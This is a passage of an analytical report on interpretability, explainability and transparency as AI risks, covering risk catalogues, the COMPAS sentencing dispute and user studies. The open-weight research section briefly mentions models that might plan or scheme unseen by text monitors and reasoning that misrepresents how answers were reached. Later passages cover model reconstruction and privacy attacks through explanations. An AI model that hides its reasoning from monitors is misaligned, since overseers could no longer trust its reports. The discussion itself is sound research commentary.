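| Mittelstadt | Interpretability |
| IBM | Lack of model transparency |
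| Schnitzer and colleagues | Lack of explainability, or transparency to end users |
| Saghiri and colleagues | Explainable AI, transparency or verifiability |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Lack of transparency or interpretability |

Other documents add more headings. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes entries from the MIT collection, has a passage from *Regulating under Uncertainty* under the heading "Opacity (the black box problem)". The passage is about systems whose decision-making even the most advanced experts cannot trace. According to PromptRiskDB, China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* uses the heading "Risks of explainability" for much the same problem.

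The heading matters because it suggests a remedy, which may not fit the problem. NIST proposes managing a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms suited to each user's role, knowledge and skill. It explicitly assumes that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context. This treats the difficulty as one of communication, so the remedy works if someone at the bank understands the network and has failed to explain it to the others. Here nobody understands the network, including the experts, so a remedy based on describing it offers little help.

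IBM's *Lack of model transparency* puts missing documentation and a lack of insight into the model's inner workings under one heading. Its example, the technical report on GPT-4, concerns only disclosure. In that report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware and training method. If the bank's staff followed this example, they could make a different mistake and mark the entry as resolved after writing excellent documentation, even though the engineer's problem remained. IBM's *Lack of AI agent transparency risk for AI* combines the same two problems for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

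Schnitzer and colleagues themselves put opacity under two headings. In their list, the hazard of poor explainability is that opaque models prevent developers from detecting faults in the data or the model. But in their case study of the network that detects electrical faults, they record the same opacity as inadequate transparency to end users.

Saghiri and colleagues have three entries under which a risk manager could plausibly record an opaque model. Their entry on explainable AI concerns the need to know the rationale behind a decision, and their entry on transparency includes the "underlying computation of the learning model". Their entry on verifiability describes AI systems as black boxes that give no information about what leads them to their predictions. Two managers at the same bank might well choose different entries.

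### How catalogues divide the ground

As of February 2025, IBM's risk atlas had seven entries on the subject, none of them called interpretability. Four were under explainability: inaccessible training data, untraceable attribution, unexplainable output and unreliable source attribution. The other three were under governance and covered lack of transparency about data, models and systems. IBM's *Lack of system transparency risk for AI* deals only with missing documentation, so it matches transparency as defined here. The entry on models is broader because it includes the failure to understand a neural network's inner workings. That is a difficult technical problem, but IBM classes the whole governance group as "non-technical risks".

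At the other extreme, Steimers and Schneider (2022) cover transparency and explainability in a single entry. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) summarises their scheme, which separates ethical aspects of AI, such as fairness and privacy, from factors that affect a system's reliability and robustness. The joint entry is in the second group. In the text that PromptRiskDB reproduces, the two terms still have separate definitions. Explainability concerns the factors that influence a system's results, put in a form people can understand, and transparency concerns information about the model behind the decision. Such a joint entry does little harm if its users read the definitions as well as the title.

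MIT's collection goes further and puts entries from many catalogues into one subdomain, 7.4, "Lack of transparency or interpretability". PromptRiskDB lists 41 entries there from 22 documents, including six from IBM and four each from Saghiri and colleagues and from Schnitzer and colleagues. The subdomain's description covers difficulties in "understanding or explaining" how AI systems make decisions. It does not mention withheld information, although several of IBM's entries are about that.

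One entry in the subdomain, quoted by PromptRiskDB, is about users' need to learn prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests to an AI system. That is a gap in users' training, which better disclosure or a more readable model would do little to fix. MIT's researchers also recorded when each risk arises. They placed 21 of the 41 entries after deployment and five before it, and marked the rest as "other" or left them uncoded. If most of the entries were about unreadable networks, one would expect more of them to fall before deployment, since a network becomes unreadable during training. The pattern fits a collection made up mainly of complaints that users and affected people cannot get an explanation. Either way, the total of 41 does not measure how many experts worry about the mechanism.

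The survey by Saghiri and colleagues lists 28 challenges and Schnitzer and colleagues list 24 hazards, but none of these is called interpretability. Neither source defines the word as understanding how a model's functioning is technically realised. Where "interpretability" appears in catalogue entries, it may name a field of research rather than a risk. For example, PromptRiskDB's entry on robots and self-driving cars, *Lack of transparency, explainability, and trust*, describes interpretability research as the attempt to understand how AI reaches conclusions, but its title does not include the word.

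Three more of the 41 entries come from an exploratory study of data-driven decision systems in the public sector. The researchers collected 412 papers from Web of Science, an academic database, had experts classify them by relevance, and wrote a survey based on the risks that emerged. The study identified 24 concerns, of which participants considered fairness the most severe. Participants also rated themselves as more concerned than they thought society was. The study lists interpretability and explainability separately among the concepts most relevant to responsible AI, along with fairness, bias and accountability. This is some evidence that people who work on the subject see them as separate issues. But a survey of perceptions cannot show how often either problem leads to harm, or whether fixing one would help with the other.

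The catalogues offer little support for the idea that raising one property raises the others. Saghiri and colleagues write that the transparency challenge "implicitly leads to" challenges of accountability and explainability, which links the problems without showing that solving one would solve another. Elsewhere they suggest that explainability may not be enough to bring transparency. Schnitzer and colleagues discuss interactions mainly as a danger, because treating one hazard can make another worse. Their example is a change that makes a model more robust but less accurate, and they recommend testing again after every fix. NIST's statement that the three characteristics "support each other" is the strongest claim of this kind in these documents, but NIST presents no evidence alongside it.

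### One vocabulary or several

*The AI risk repository* sets out to address a lack of shared understanding of AI risks. For example, if a regulator ordered every lender to improve the interpretability of its credit model, one bank could follow NIST and print a sentence beside each score saying what the score means. Another could follow the technical literature and replace its neural network with a shallow decision tree, losing some accuracy. Both could claim to have complied, and the regulator would have no way to compare them.

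The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. Broniatowski wanted to help designers present outputs to people who think in different ways, so he divided the subject by mental process. ISO/IEC needed a word broad enough to cover requirements in many laws. A catalogue for a company's risk department has to group problems by who can fix them. A single set of definitions would serve some of these purposes badly, and changing established ones is difficult. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) notes that organisations may already have categorised their assets under existing definitions.

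Bagehorn and colleagues, who work on IBM's atlas, want it to provide a shared vocabulary, but they have also built software that links its entries to those in other catalogues and lets organisations add their own definitions. These links help readers find related entries but are much less useful for deciding whether two entries mean the same thing. The atlas page for hallucination, in which a model generates false content, lists two related risks from elsewhere. One is NIST's "confabulation", which is essentially the same fault. The other, from a list by the security organisation OWASP, is "overreliance", which is something users do, so a bank that treated all three as equivalent might retrain its staff when it needed to fix its model.

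Documents aimed at the same companies should not use one word for opposite things, even if their different purposes justify different levels of detail. Broniatowski could have written "meaning of the output" instead of "interpretability" without changing the psychological argument, and so avoided a clash with years of technical writing. Since neither side is likely to give up its vocabulary soon, the most practical course is for companies and regulators to write down what is missing and who lacks it. "Our engineers cannot say how the network computes the score" is longer than "poor explainability", but a supervisor in any country would understand it. ISO/IEC's draft similarly replaced "black box" with two more exact terms, and NIST could make similar changes in its revision.

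## Why they count as separate risks and why they are treated as connected

A bank's risk department could record an unreadable network, an unhelpful refusal letter and an unpublished error rate as three risks or as one. The argument for recording three has these premises:

- Each property can be missing while the other two are present.
- Each absence does a different kind of harm.
- Each absence needs a different remedy, usually from different people.

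If all of this is true, a bank that fixes one problem will still have the other two and will probably need different people to deal with them.

### COMPAS and the secret formula

The best-known dispute about a secret scoring formula concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), an American tool that estimates whether a person will reoffend. Northpointe, which designed the tool and now trades as equivant, bases the scores on criminal records and an interview.

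The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) reviewed a judge's use of the COMPAS tool at sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales, and the judge cited the rating, among other reasons, when he ruled out probation. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. An expert witness testified that the court did not know whether the tool had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

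Loomis lost 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court held that judges may consider COMPAS scores within certain limits. One limit is that the report must carry a written warning that the company has used its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs the factors.

The formula may be quite simple. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the one that the company's guide gives for the risk of violent reoffending. In slightly tidier notation, it is

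score = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(vocation and education) + w₅(history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight whose value the guide does not give. The last three inputs are summaries of answers to a questionnaire. The company then converts the result to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a local population. Anyone who had the weights and the summaries could work out the score by hand.

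Published sources disagree on how many inputs COMPAS has. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study at a New Mexico jail, describes a tool that turns 137 questions into risk classifications. The company equivant insists in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions concern a person's needs. Rudin and her co-authors first criticised COMPAS for relying on 137 variables but later accepted that the violence score uses at most 26.

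In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) respond to a complaint from the company that owns COMPAS that they "conflate complexity of method, complexity of model, interpretability, and secrecy". The company was right that these are different things, although the 2018 paper it criticized had listed "complicated" and "proprietary" as separate faults. If COMPAS is as simple as the company says, anyone with the full formula could understand it, and defendants' main obstacle is secrecy. But outsiders cannot check whether it is that simple, because the full formula is secret.

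### Eight combinations

The opposite extreme is a language model whose developer releases its weights, training data and code, as the Swiss consortium did. Outsiders can examine all of these, but nobody can say how the network as a whole works, and the explanations the model writes for its answers may not give the real reasons.

People can get useful reasons for a model's decisions even when the model is secret and nobody understands it. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, distinguish counterfactuals and similar methods from those that examine a model's inner workings. A bank could give an applicant a counterfactual, meaning a change to the application that would have altered the decision, without publishing anything or understanding its network.

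Each of these cases has only one of the three properties, so together they show that none guarantees another. Showing that the three are separate also requires cases in which only one is missing. The table gives an example of every combination, with matters of degree rounded to yes or no.

| Case | Interpretable | Explainable | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published five-node decision tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
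| Secret scorecard, with accurate reasons for each refusal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published linear model with 10,000 features | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bank's network, published, with counterfactuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| COMPAS, if its owner's account is right | Yes | No | No |
| Secret network, with counterfactuals | No | Yes | No |
| Language model released with its data and code | No | No | Yes |
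| Secret network, with no reasons given | No | No | No |

American credit law allows something close to the secret scorecard.

Explainability is the hardest of the three to lose on its own, because if a model is public and people can follow it, someone can usually turn its workings into reasons. The exception is a model in which the result has too many small causes. Suppose an applicant scores 582 on the linear model with 10,000 features and needs 620 for a loan. The 38-point gap is the net effect of 4,000 small additions and deductions, none larger than a tenth of a point. An engineer could check every step in a week or two. But the bank could not give her a short, true reason for the refusal, and no single change would get her the loan. A lender would have little reason to build such a model, so this separation matters less in practice than the others.

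### What each absence costs

When nobody understands how a model works, the same fault can affect every decision without anyone noticing. The pneumonia model, for example, would have passed its accuracy tests and then put asthmatic patients in danger. A lack of usable reasons harms people one at a time, and can do so even when the model is right. An applicant who does not know why the bank refused her cannot tell what to change or whether to complain.

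When developers withhold information, mistakes in their own descriptions of a system can also persist for years. The formula in the COMPAS guide subtracts a fixed amount for each year of age. Rudin and colleagues tested this on records from Broward County, Florida. At any age, the lowest score should belong to someone with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors. If the formula were right, these lowest scores would fall in a straight line as age increased, but they did not. The researchers estimated that an extra year lowers the violence score by 0.205 points for people under about 22, but by only 0.025 for people over about 48.

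This matters because the news organisation ProPublica assumed a straight-line relationship with age when it concluded that black defendants received higher scores even after allowing for sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues argue that its analysis cannot support that conclusion. They cannot confirm their own reconstruction either, because they lack the real formula and many of the questionnaire answers. The company replied that the guide gave only an informal description for practitioners. Rudin and colleagues reasonably object that the guide gives an equation, and they take the reply as a sign that the company may have transformed the age figures. The company could have settled the question by publishing the full formula.

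A method from disaster research helps show why these are different harms. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) divides a risk into the hazard, exposure (who or what it could harm) and vulnerability (how susceptible they are). Nobody can stop a volcano from erupting, but a government can reduce exposure by banning building nearby and reduce vulnerability by planning evacuations.

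In the loan case, engineers who cannot understand how the network works may leave a hazard in place. Applicants who are given no reasons for a decision are more vulnerable because they cannot correct mistakes. If the developer publishes nothing, exposure can grow as other banks buy the same faulty model without being warned. These problems match hazard, vulnerability and exposure only loosely, since published error rates might also make applicants less vulnerable by helping their lawyers. Still, the match suggests that a bank could reduce one part of the risk without reducing the others.

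### Where opacity comes from and who can reduce it

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or governments. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code. The third is the model itself, which has so many interacting parts, and calculates in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even a trained person with full access cannot follow it.

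Burrell was classifying causes of opacity, but each corresponds roughly to one of the three properties.

| Source of opacity | Property it mainly reduces | Remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Transparency | Disclosure | Managers, or a regulator who compels them |
| Lack of technical literacy | Explainability | Reasons in plain words, or training | Staff who deal with applicants, or teachers |
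| Scale | Interpretability | A simpler model, or research on the existing one | Engineers and researchers |

The match is closest for secrecy and weakest for literacy. Teaching everyone to program would not give an applicant an explanation if the bank's letter contained no reasons. Even so, the remedies are clearly different. A court could order a company to publish its code, but that order would not enable the public to understand the code or researchers to make sense of a large network.

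Schnitzer and colleagues reached a similar division by sorting hazards according to when, how and by whom a company should treat them. They class poor development documentation and poor transparency to users as procedural, meaning they come from people's actions and decisions, and lack of explainability as socio-technical. A company can assess the procedural hazards by having staff justify their choices in writing and a second person review them. Assessing explainability requires both measurement and human judgement. The developer is mainly responsible for documentation and explainability, while transparency to users requires a wider group that includes experts in the field where the system is used.

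The premise that different people do this work is not always true. The work requires different skills and authority, but in a small company the same three people might do all of it.

### Whether three entries are too many

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that there is an important "black box problem" to divide into separate risks. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when people apply them to algorithms. She also argues that interpretability is often a means to an end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that people who treat it as the goal overlook other ways to achieve that end.

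Krishnan adds that knowing what caused an output does not justify it. She compares this to a person who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes "how their neurons are firing" (quoted in *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's 2021 summary of Krishnan's paper).

On this view, the bank should list discrimination and unjustified refusals as its risks and consider any method that reduces them. Alcarva's study of a digital lender supports this, since he found and largely corrected a disparity without examining the network's internal workings.

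Krishnan's argument is strongest when people already know which fault to look for. Alcarva knew he was looking for unequal treatment, but nobody would have checked whether the pneumonia model favoured asthmatic patients unless they had seen the pattern or already suspected it. Checking for a known fault from outside can also go wrong. According to Rudin and colleagues, ProPublica's analysis of racial bias in COMPAS failed because it made a false assumption about the formula. They concede that a more flexible treatment of age could have reduced this problem, so the case does not prove that outside testers need to know the formula.

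Someone who accepts that interpretability is only a means can still take opacity seriously. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it threatens two purposes, which are making sure that a model works on new patients and helping clinicians make good decisions with it. A hospital's engineers need to know what the model relies on to predict where it will fail, whereas a doctor needs reasons that help her decide whether to follow its advice for a particular patient. If the properties are means to different ends, there is reason to list them separately.

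Krishnan fairly criticises much of the literature for using vague words. Narrower definitions partly answer this criticism, since anyone can check whether a company has published its model's weights, but people must still judge how much understanding is enough. She does not claim that her case for dropping the concepts is decisive.

A more practical objection is that three entries count one problem three times. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants in a year. Understanding the network would have prevented 60 of these refusals, usable reasons would have let 50 of the applicants get the decision reversed, and published error rates would have prompted a regulator to step in before 40 of the refusals happened. A register that adds up the three entries will show 150 wrong refusals, when there were 100.

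A tally of losses should therefore count the 100 refusals once, as the harm, and list the lack of interpretability, explainability and transparency as separate causes, even though they overlap. If the bank only publishes its error rates, it will still wrongly refuse 60 people. Its next step should depend on how many of those 60 would benefit from a better letter and how many from a better understanding of the network, and a single entry called "opacity" would not help the bank decide.

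### What connects them

The most obvious connection is a shared cause, the complexity of the model. A network with billions of parameters is hard to understand, and its complexity also makes it hard to find a short, accurate explanation of a decision. Complexity limits disclosure too, because a developer cannot describe a mechanism that it has not worked out. Rudin and colleagues point out that complexity also makes typing errors, which are common in manually entered data, much harder to find. Some people have received wrong COMPAS scores because their criminal histories contained errors.

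Secrecy can also be a shared cause of these risks. The makers of COMPAS could presumably have told Loomis which factors raised his score and by how much, but nobody in the courtroom could, because the company withheld the weights. Loomis therefore lacked an explanation even though the formula may have been simple.

The properties also share a remedy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for inherently interpretable models, which supply their own faithful explanations. Rudin and colleagues give an example that an algorithm found for predicting arrests. It predicts an arrest in any of these cases, and otherwise predicts none:

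- The person is a man aged 19 or 20.
- The person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

A judge could memorise this rule, a defendant could see which line applied to him, and a court could publish it in a single paragraph. The researchers do not recommend using the rule, but anyone who reads it can object to it, for example because it treats men and women differently. They report that simple models predict reoffending about as accurately as complicated ones, so courts may lose little accuracy by using a simple model. However, a company can still keep a simple model secret, even if it is only a three-line rule.

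Mutual support is a stronger kind of connection, in which improving one property improves another. NIST suggests that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor, and lend themselves to more thorough documentation and audit. By "explainable", NIST means that the system's mechanism is known, which this report calls interpretability, so this would be a case of interpretability helping transparency.

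The COMPAS dispute suggests how transparency could help explainability. Rudin and colleagues consider a judge who wants to give a defendant credit for joining a drug treatment programme. If she does not know how many points his age and criminal record contributed, she cannot weigh the programme on the same scale. If she knew the weights, she could adjust the risk estimate sensibly and explain her adjustment to him.

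Interpretability and transparency may go together because they share a cause or because each supports the other, and these explanations call for different policies. Suppose that simple models tend to be both well understood and well documented. In a survey of banks, interpretability and transparency would then be correlated, even if neither affected the other. A regulator who took this correlation as evidence of mutual support might order banks with complex networks to publish more, without improving their engineers' understanding of the networks.

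### Three readings of "increasing one increases the others"

NIST says the properties "support each other" but does not specify how reliably. The claim is false if it means that increasing one property always increases the others. For example, if the bank publishes how often its staff override the model, transparency increases, but nobody learns anything about how the network works. The table of combinations does not refute the claim by itself, because it compares different systems and the claim is about changing a single system.

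A weaker reading is that increasing one property increases another under stated conditions. For example, publishing a model's weights might improve understanding if outside researchers have suitable tools, enough computing power and a reason to study that model. People can test such a claim if they name the conditions in advance. If they add a new condition after each failure, the claim can never be shown to be wrong, and a bank can't use it to decide what to do.

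The claim could also hold only on average. Suppose 100 banks publish fuller documentation. Understanding of their models then improves at 60, stays the same at 30, and gets worse at 10, where staff start relying on the documents instead of examining the model. If the gains and losses are similar in size, the average effect is positive. That might be enough for a regulator deciding whether to require documentation from every bank, but it is much less useful to a single bank, which cannot tell from the average whether its own understanding will improve.

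Catalogues that group the properties under one heading rarely state which of these claims, if any, they rely on. The evidence bears on each claim differently.

### When three checks fail together

The connection also affects how much protection the bank gets from having several checks. Suppose that its engineers inspect the network, its applicants challenge the reasons in their letters, and an outside auditor studies what it has published. Each check misses a given fault 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss it is

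0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. Now suppose instead that a shared cause disables all three checks 20% of the time, and that otherwise each fails independently 12.5% of the time. Each check still misses

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3

of faults, so its individual record looks exactly the same. But the probability that all three miss the fault is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

or about 20%. Out of 1,000 faults, about 202 would get past every check instead of 27.

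The shared cause might be a network so complex that the engineers cannot find the fault, the letters give the wrong reasons and the published documents repeat the engineers' mistake. It might also be a single faulty description that everyone trusts. If a journalist, a defence expert and a judge all relied on the formula in the COMPAS guide, they could all make the same mistake about age, and their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

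If all the checks were independent, adding a fourth that also misses 30% of faults would cut the joint failure rate from 2.7% to 0.8%. But if the shared cause also disables the fourth check, the rate would stay at about 20%. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would reduce the rate for the original three checks to about 10%. In this example, the bank would do better to simplify the model, or to give the auditor a source of information that does not depend on the engineers, than to hire another reviewer who reads the same documents.

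Separate checks are still worthwhile. When the shared cause is absent, one check alone misses 12.5% of faults, while all three together miss about 0.2%. A bank that merged the checks into one because the properties are connected would lose that protection. Even though the properties are distinct, multiplying the three individual miss rates would badly underestimate the bank's risk, because the shared cause can make all three checks miss the same fault.

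The bank cannot tell from each check's own record whether the checks fail independently or share a cause, because the miss rate is 30% either way. It could find out by planting 100 known faults in test copies of the system and counting how many get past all three checks. The count should be about three if the checks fail independently and about 20 if they share a cause like the one in the example.

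## Whether more transparency brings more understanding

If the bank published its network's parameters, outside researchers could study them, and a loan officer could look at them when deciding whether to trust a score. Experiments on other models suggest that the researchers would gain more than the officer.

### What published weights let outsiders find

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for hidden planning in five open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model that can plan without writing the plan down might also scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it contains a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it.

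In one test, the models had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the indefinite article. When they set these features to zero, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely, even in the mid-sized models that often got it wrong. Multiplying random features had no such benefit. This is good causal evidence that the models plan, though only a word or so ahead.

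The models planned less when they wrote rhyming couplets. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line on the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme led up to the new ending no better than the original words did. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, does seem to build a line towards its rhyme.

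An outsider studying a closed model could have counted the wrong articles but could not have found or changed the features. The earlier causal evidence of planning came from an experiment on Haiku, which outsiders could not repeat because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about closed models in general, which it considers useless for studying mechanisms. It also doubts many studies of closed models' behaviour, because a company can change a model without notice and outsiders cannot separate the model from the hidden instructions and filters around it. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023.

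Michaelov and colleagues think open weights are only "sometimes" enough for research on mechanisms, because some questions also require the training data. Hanna and Ameisen faced a version of this problem when they tested models on couplets. They had a language model write the opening lines so that the models being tested would not simply recite poems from their training. With the training data, they could have checked for such poems directly.

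Their method also requires a separately trained dictionary of features for each model, and they studied only one family partly because comparable models lacked such dictionaries. The computing took only about a day on one high-end processor. The expertise was harder to obtain, as Ameisen works at Anthropic, where the method originated. The Qwen models were also too weak to show some of the behaviour that most concerns safety researchers, such as writing out reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

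### A structure that people can inspect but not follow

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but insufficient for comprehension. By transparency they mean that a model's structure is open to inspection and consists of intelligible parts, which combines disclosure with some of what this report calls interpretability. They adopt a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

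Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Context)

Seeing a model's structure helps only if someone reasons well about what the model reveals, given the situation and what they already know.

People can misread even a small decision tree. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people who saw a picture of a tree tended to assume that the feature in its first question was the most important, which is not always true. Suppose the first question in the bank's tree is whether the applicant rents or owns her home. The bank then refuses renters with more than two missed payments and owners with more than three. The first question affects only applicants with exactly three missed payments, so the number of missed payments matters far more. Someone who saw the whole tree could still wrongly tell a refused applicant that renting was the main problem.

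Software can pick out the few branches of a very large tree that matter to one applicant. It can also compare two neighbouring endpoints, one that approves and one that refuses, and report how they differ. A program can therefore supply the reasoning in the formula, and the bank could make a published tree easier to understand without disclosing anything more.

The argument that transparency is not sufficient for understanding is convincing, but the claim that it is necessary needs qualifying if transparency means disclosure. A bank's engineers can understand a model that the bank keeps secret, so disclosure is necessary only for outsiders. Even outsiders can learn something without disclosure, from counterfactuals. Sokol and Vogt accept that these can be true to a model's behaviour, although each gives only a partial view.

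### Pricing flats with the model in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on whether seeing how a model works helps its users. In these experiments, 3,800 people in the United States, not chosen for expertise, estimated the sale prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with a model's prediction to help them.

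The researchers used two linear models, one with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and one with eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and the two models were built to give the same predictions for nearly all the flats in the test. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model looked on the screen.

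In the first experiment, people began by guessing what the model would predict, which directly tests Lipton's simulatability. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights did much better than the rest. The published test statistic implies a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. But people who saw all eight weights predicted the model least accurately of the four groups, worse even than those who saw no weights.

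Next, people saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate. On ordinary flats the model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better by copying it. People who saw the simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature model with its weights hidden.

The researchers also included a flat that the models priced badly, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models valued it at $1.5 million because they added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the two weights could have noticed this, but they still valued the flat at $1.48 million on average. People who saw weights generally stayed closer to the model's figure than people who did not.

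That flat was invented, so it had no true price to check estimates against. A real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms did have one, and there too people who saw the weights made less accurate estimates. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than any group that had a model.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting the large error? |
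|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design, New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half the people saw a warning on unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The harm was modest. For the three-bathroom flat, the test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.35 in the second and fourth.

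Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the most likely cause is information overload, meaning that people looking at the weights paid less attention to the flat. This fits the third experiment, in which people had already studied each flat, and the fourth, in which a red message pointed out the odd layout. A second cause may have contributed in the first two experiments. People with a hidden model assumed that it would allow for the layout, guessed a lower price for it, and may then have stuck close to that guess. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and the harm remained, so this second cause cannot be the whole explanation.

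The evidence for overload is still indirect because nobody measured where participants looked. The warning also told participants to take the unusual layout into account, which could have made everyone lower their estimates whatever the original cause. The participants were laypeople using linear models for a short online task, so loan officers with years of experience might behave differently.

Seeing the weights distracted people pricing flats, but it helped the researchers predict where the models would fail. They could design the three-bathroom flat because they had read the weights and seen that the models overvalued bathrooms. This complicates the lesson that hiding the weights is safer.

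### Later tests

The finding about complexity agrees with other work. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output, or to say how it would change if an input changed. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations in the model rose.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals. Half of them saw graphs of how the model used each factor, such as temperature or time of day. Among the people who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs relied on it, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. The average error was 109 bicycles with the graphs and 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

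These results do not rule out a small benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed almost 1,300 people to detect one reliably. Letting people adjust the prediction by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who relied on the model from 51.1% to 73.9%, a much clearer difference. The study did not include deliberately large errors, so it cannot show whether the harm found with the flats occurs more generally.

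People's own reports are a poor measure of whether disclosure has helped them understand a system. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), participants reported understanding the model best when the software explained nothing about it, perhaps because people who see no details do not realise how much they are missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar problem with written reasoning. People's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even if the reasoning was flawed.

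Professionals doing their own work may gain more from transparency. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) gave eight sleep specialists an AI system that marks brief disturbances in recordings of patients' sleep. When the specialists used it to check work they had already done, a "white-box" version improved their performance by about 30% more than an unexplained one, though using it took longer.

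The study had only eight specialists, and "white-box" here meant that they saw feature attributions and confidence scores, not how the network's parts worked. Their improvement is therefore evidence that explanations help, but not that disclosing a model's internals does. They also checked the recordings after forming their own view, much like the people in the third flat experiment.

### Why understanding does not make companies disclose

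A developer that understands its model better has more to disclose. For example, Anthropic could correct Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleading 0% misbehaviour rate because its researchers had looked inside the model.

There is little recent evidence that a better understanding of AI models makes companies more open about them. Researchers got better at tracing circuits between 2024 and 2025, but scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell over the same period. Changes to the index's indicators and the companies it covered explain only part of the drop. OpenAI and Google both published interpretability research in 2025, but neither earned a point that year in the index category that covers a model's size and architecture.

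The comparison shows that ignorance is not the main obstacle to disclosure. A company knows how many parameters its model has and which data it bought, and can publish both without interpretability research. The two trends probably have separate causes, so the comparison does not show that understanding discourages disclosure, but better understanding may still give a company new things to hide. If the bank's engineers discovered that the network was using postcodes as a stand-in for race, the bank's lawyers might well advise against publishing that.

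Explanations can also reveal more than a company intends. If a linear credit model has 50 inputs, a competitor who sees only the scores needs 51 well-chosen applications to work out the weights and the baseline. If the bank also tells each applicant how much her score would change per unit of each input, one application is enough, because those figures are the weights. Neural networks are harder to copy, since the effect of an input varies from one applicant to another. But Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) that explanations of this kind let an outsider reconstruct a network with far fewer queries than its outputs alone would require.

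Explanations can also leak private data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Reza Shokri and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks that try to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A model often responds differently to records it has trained on, and some attributions reflect this difference. If the bank had trained a model only on customers in debt counselling, learning that a neighbour was in the training data would reveal that she had been in counselling. Explanations that cite similar past cases are even riskier, because they may show someone else's record directly.

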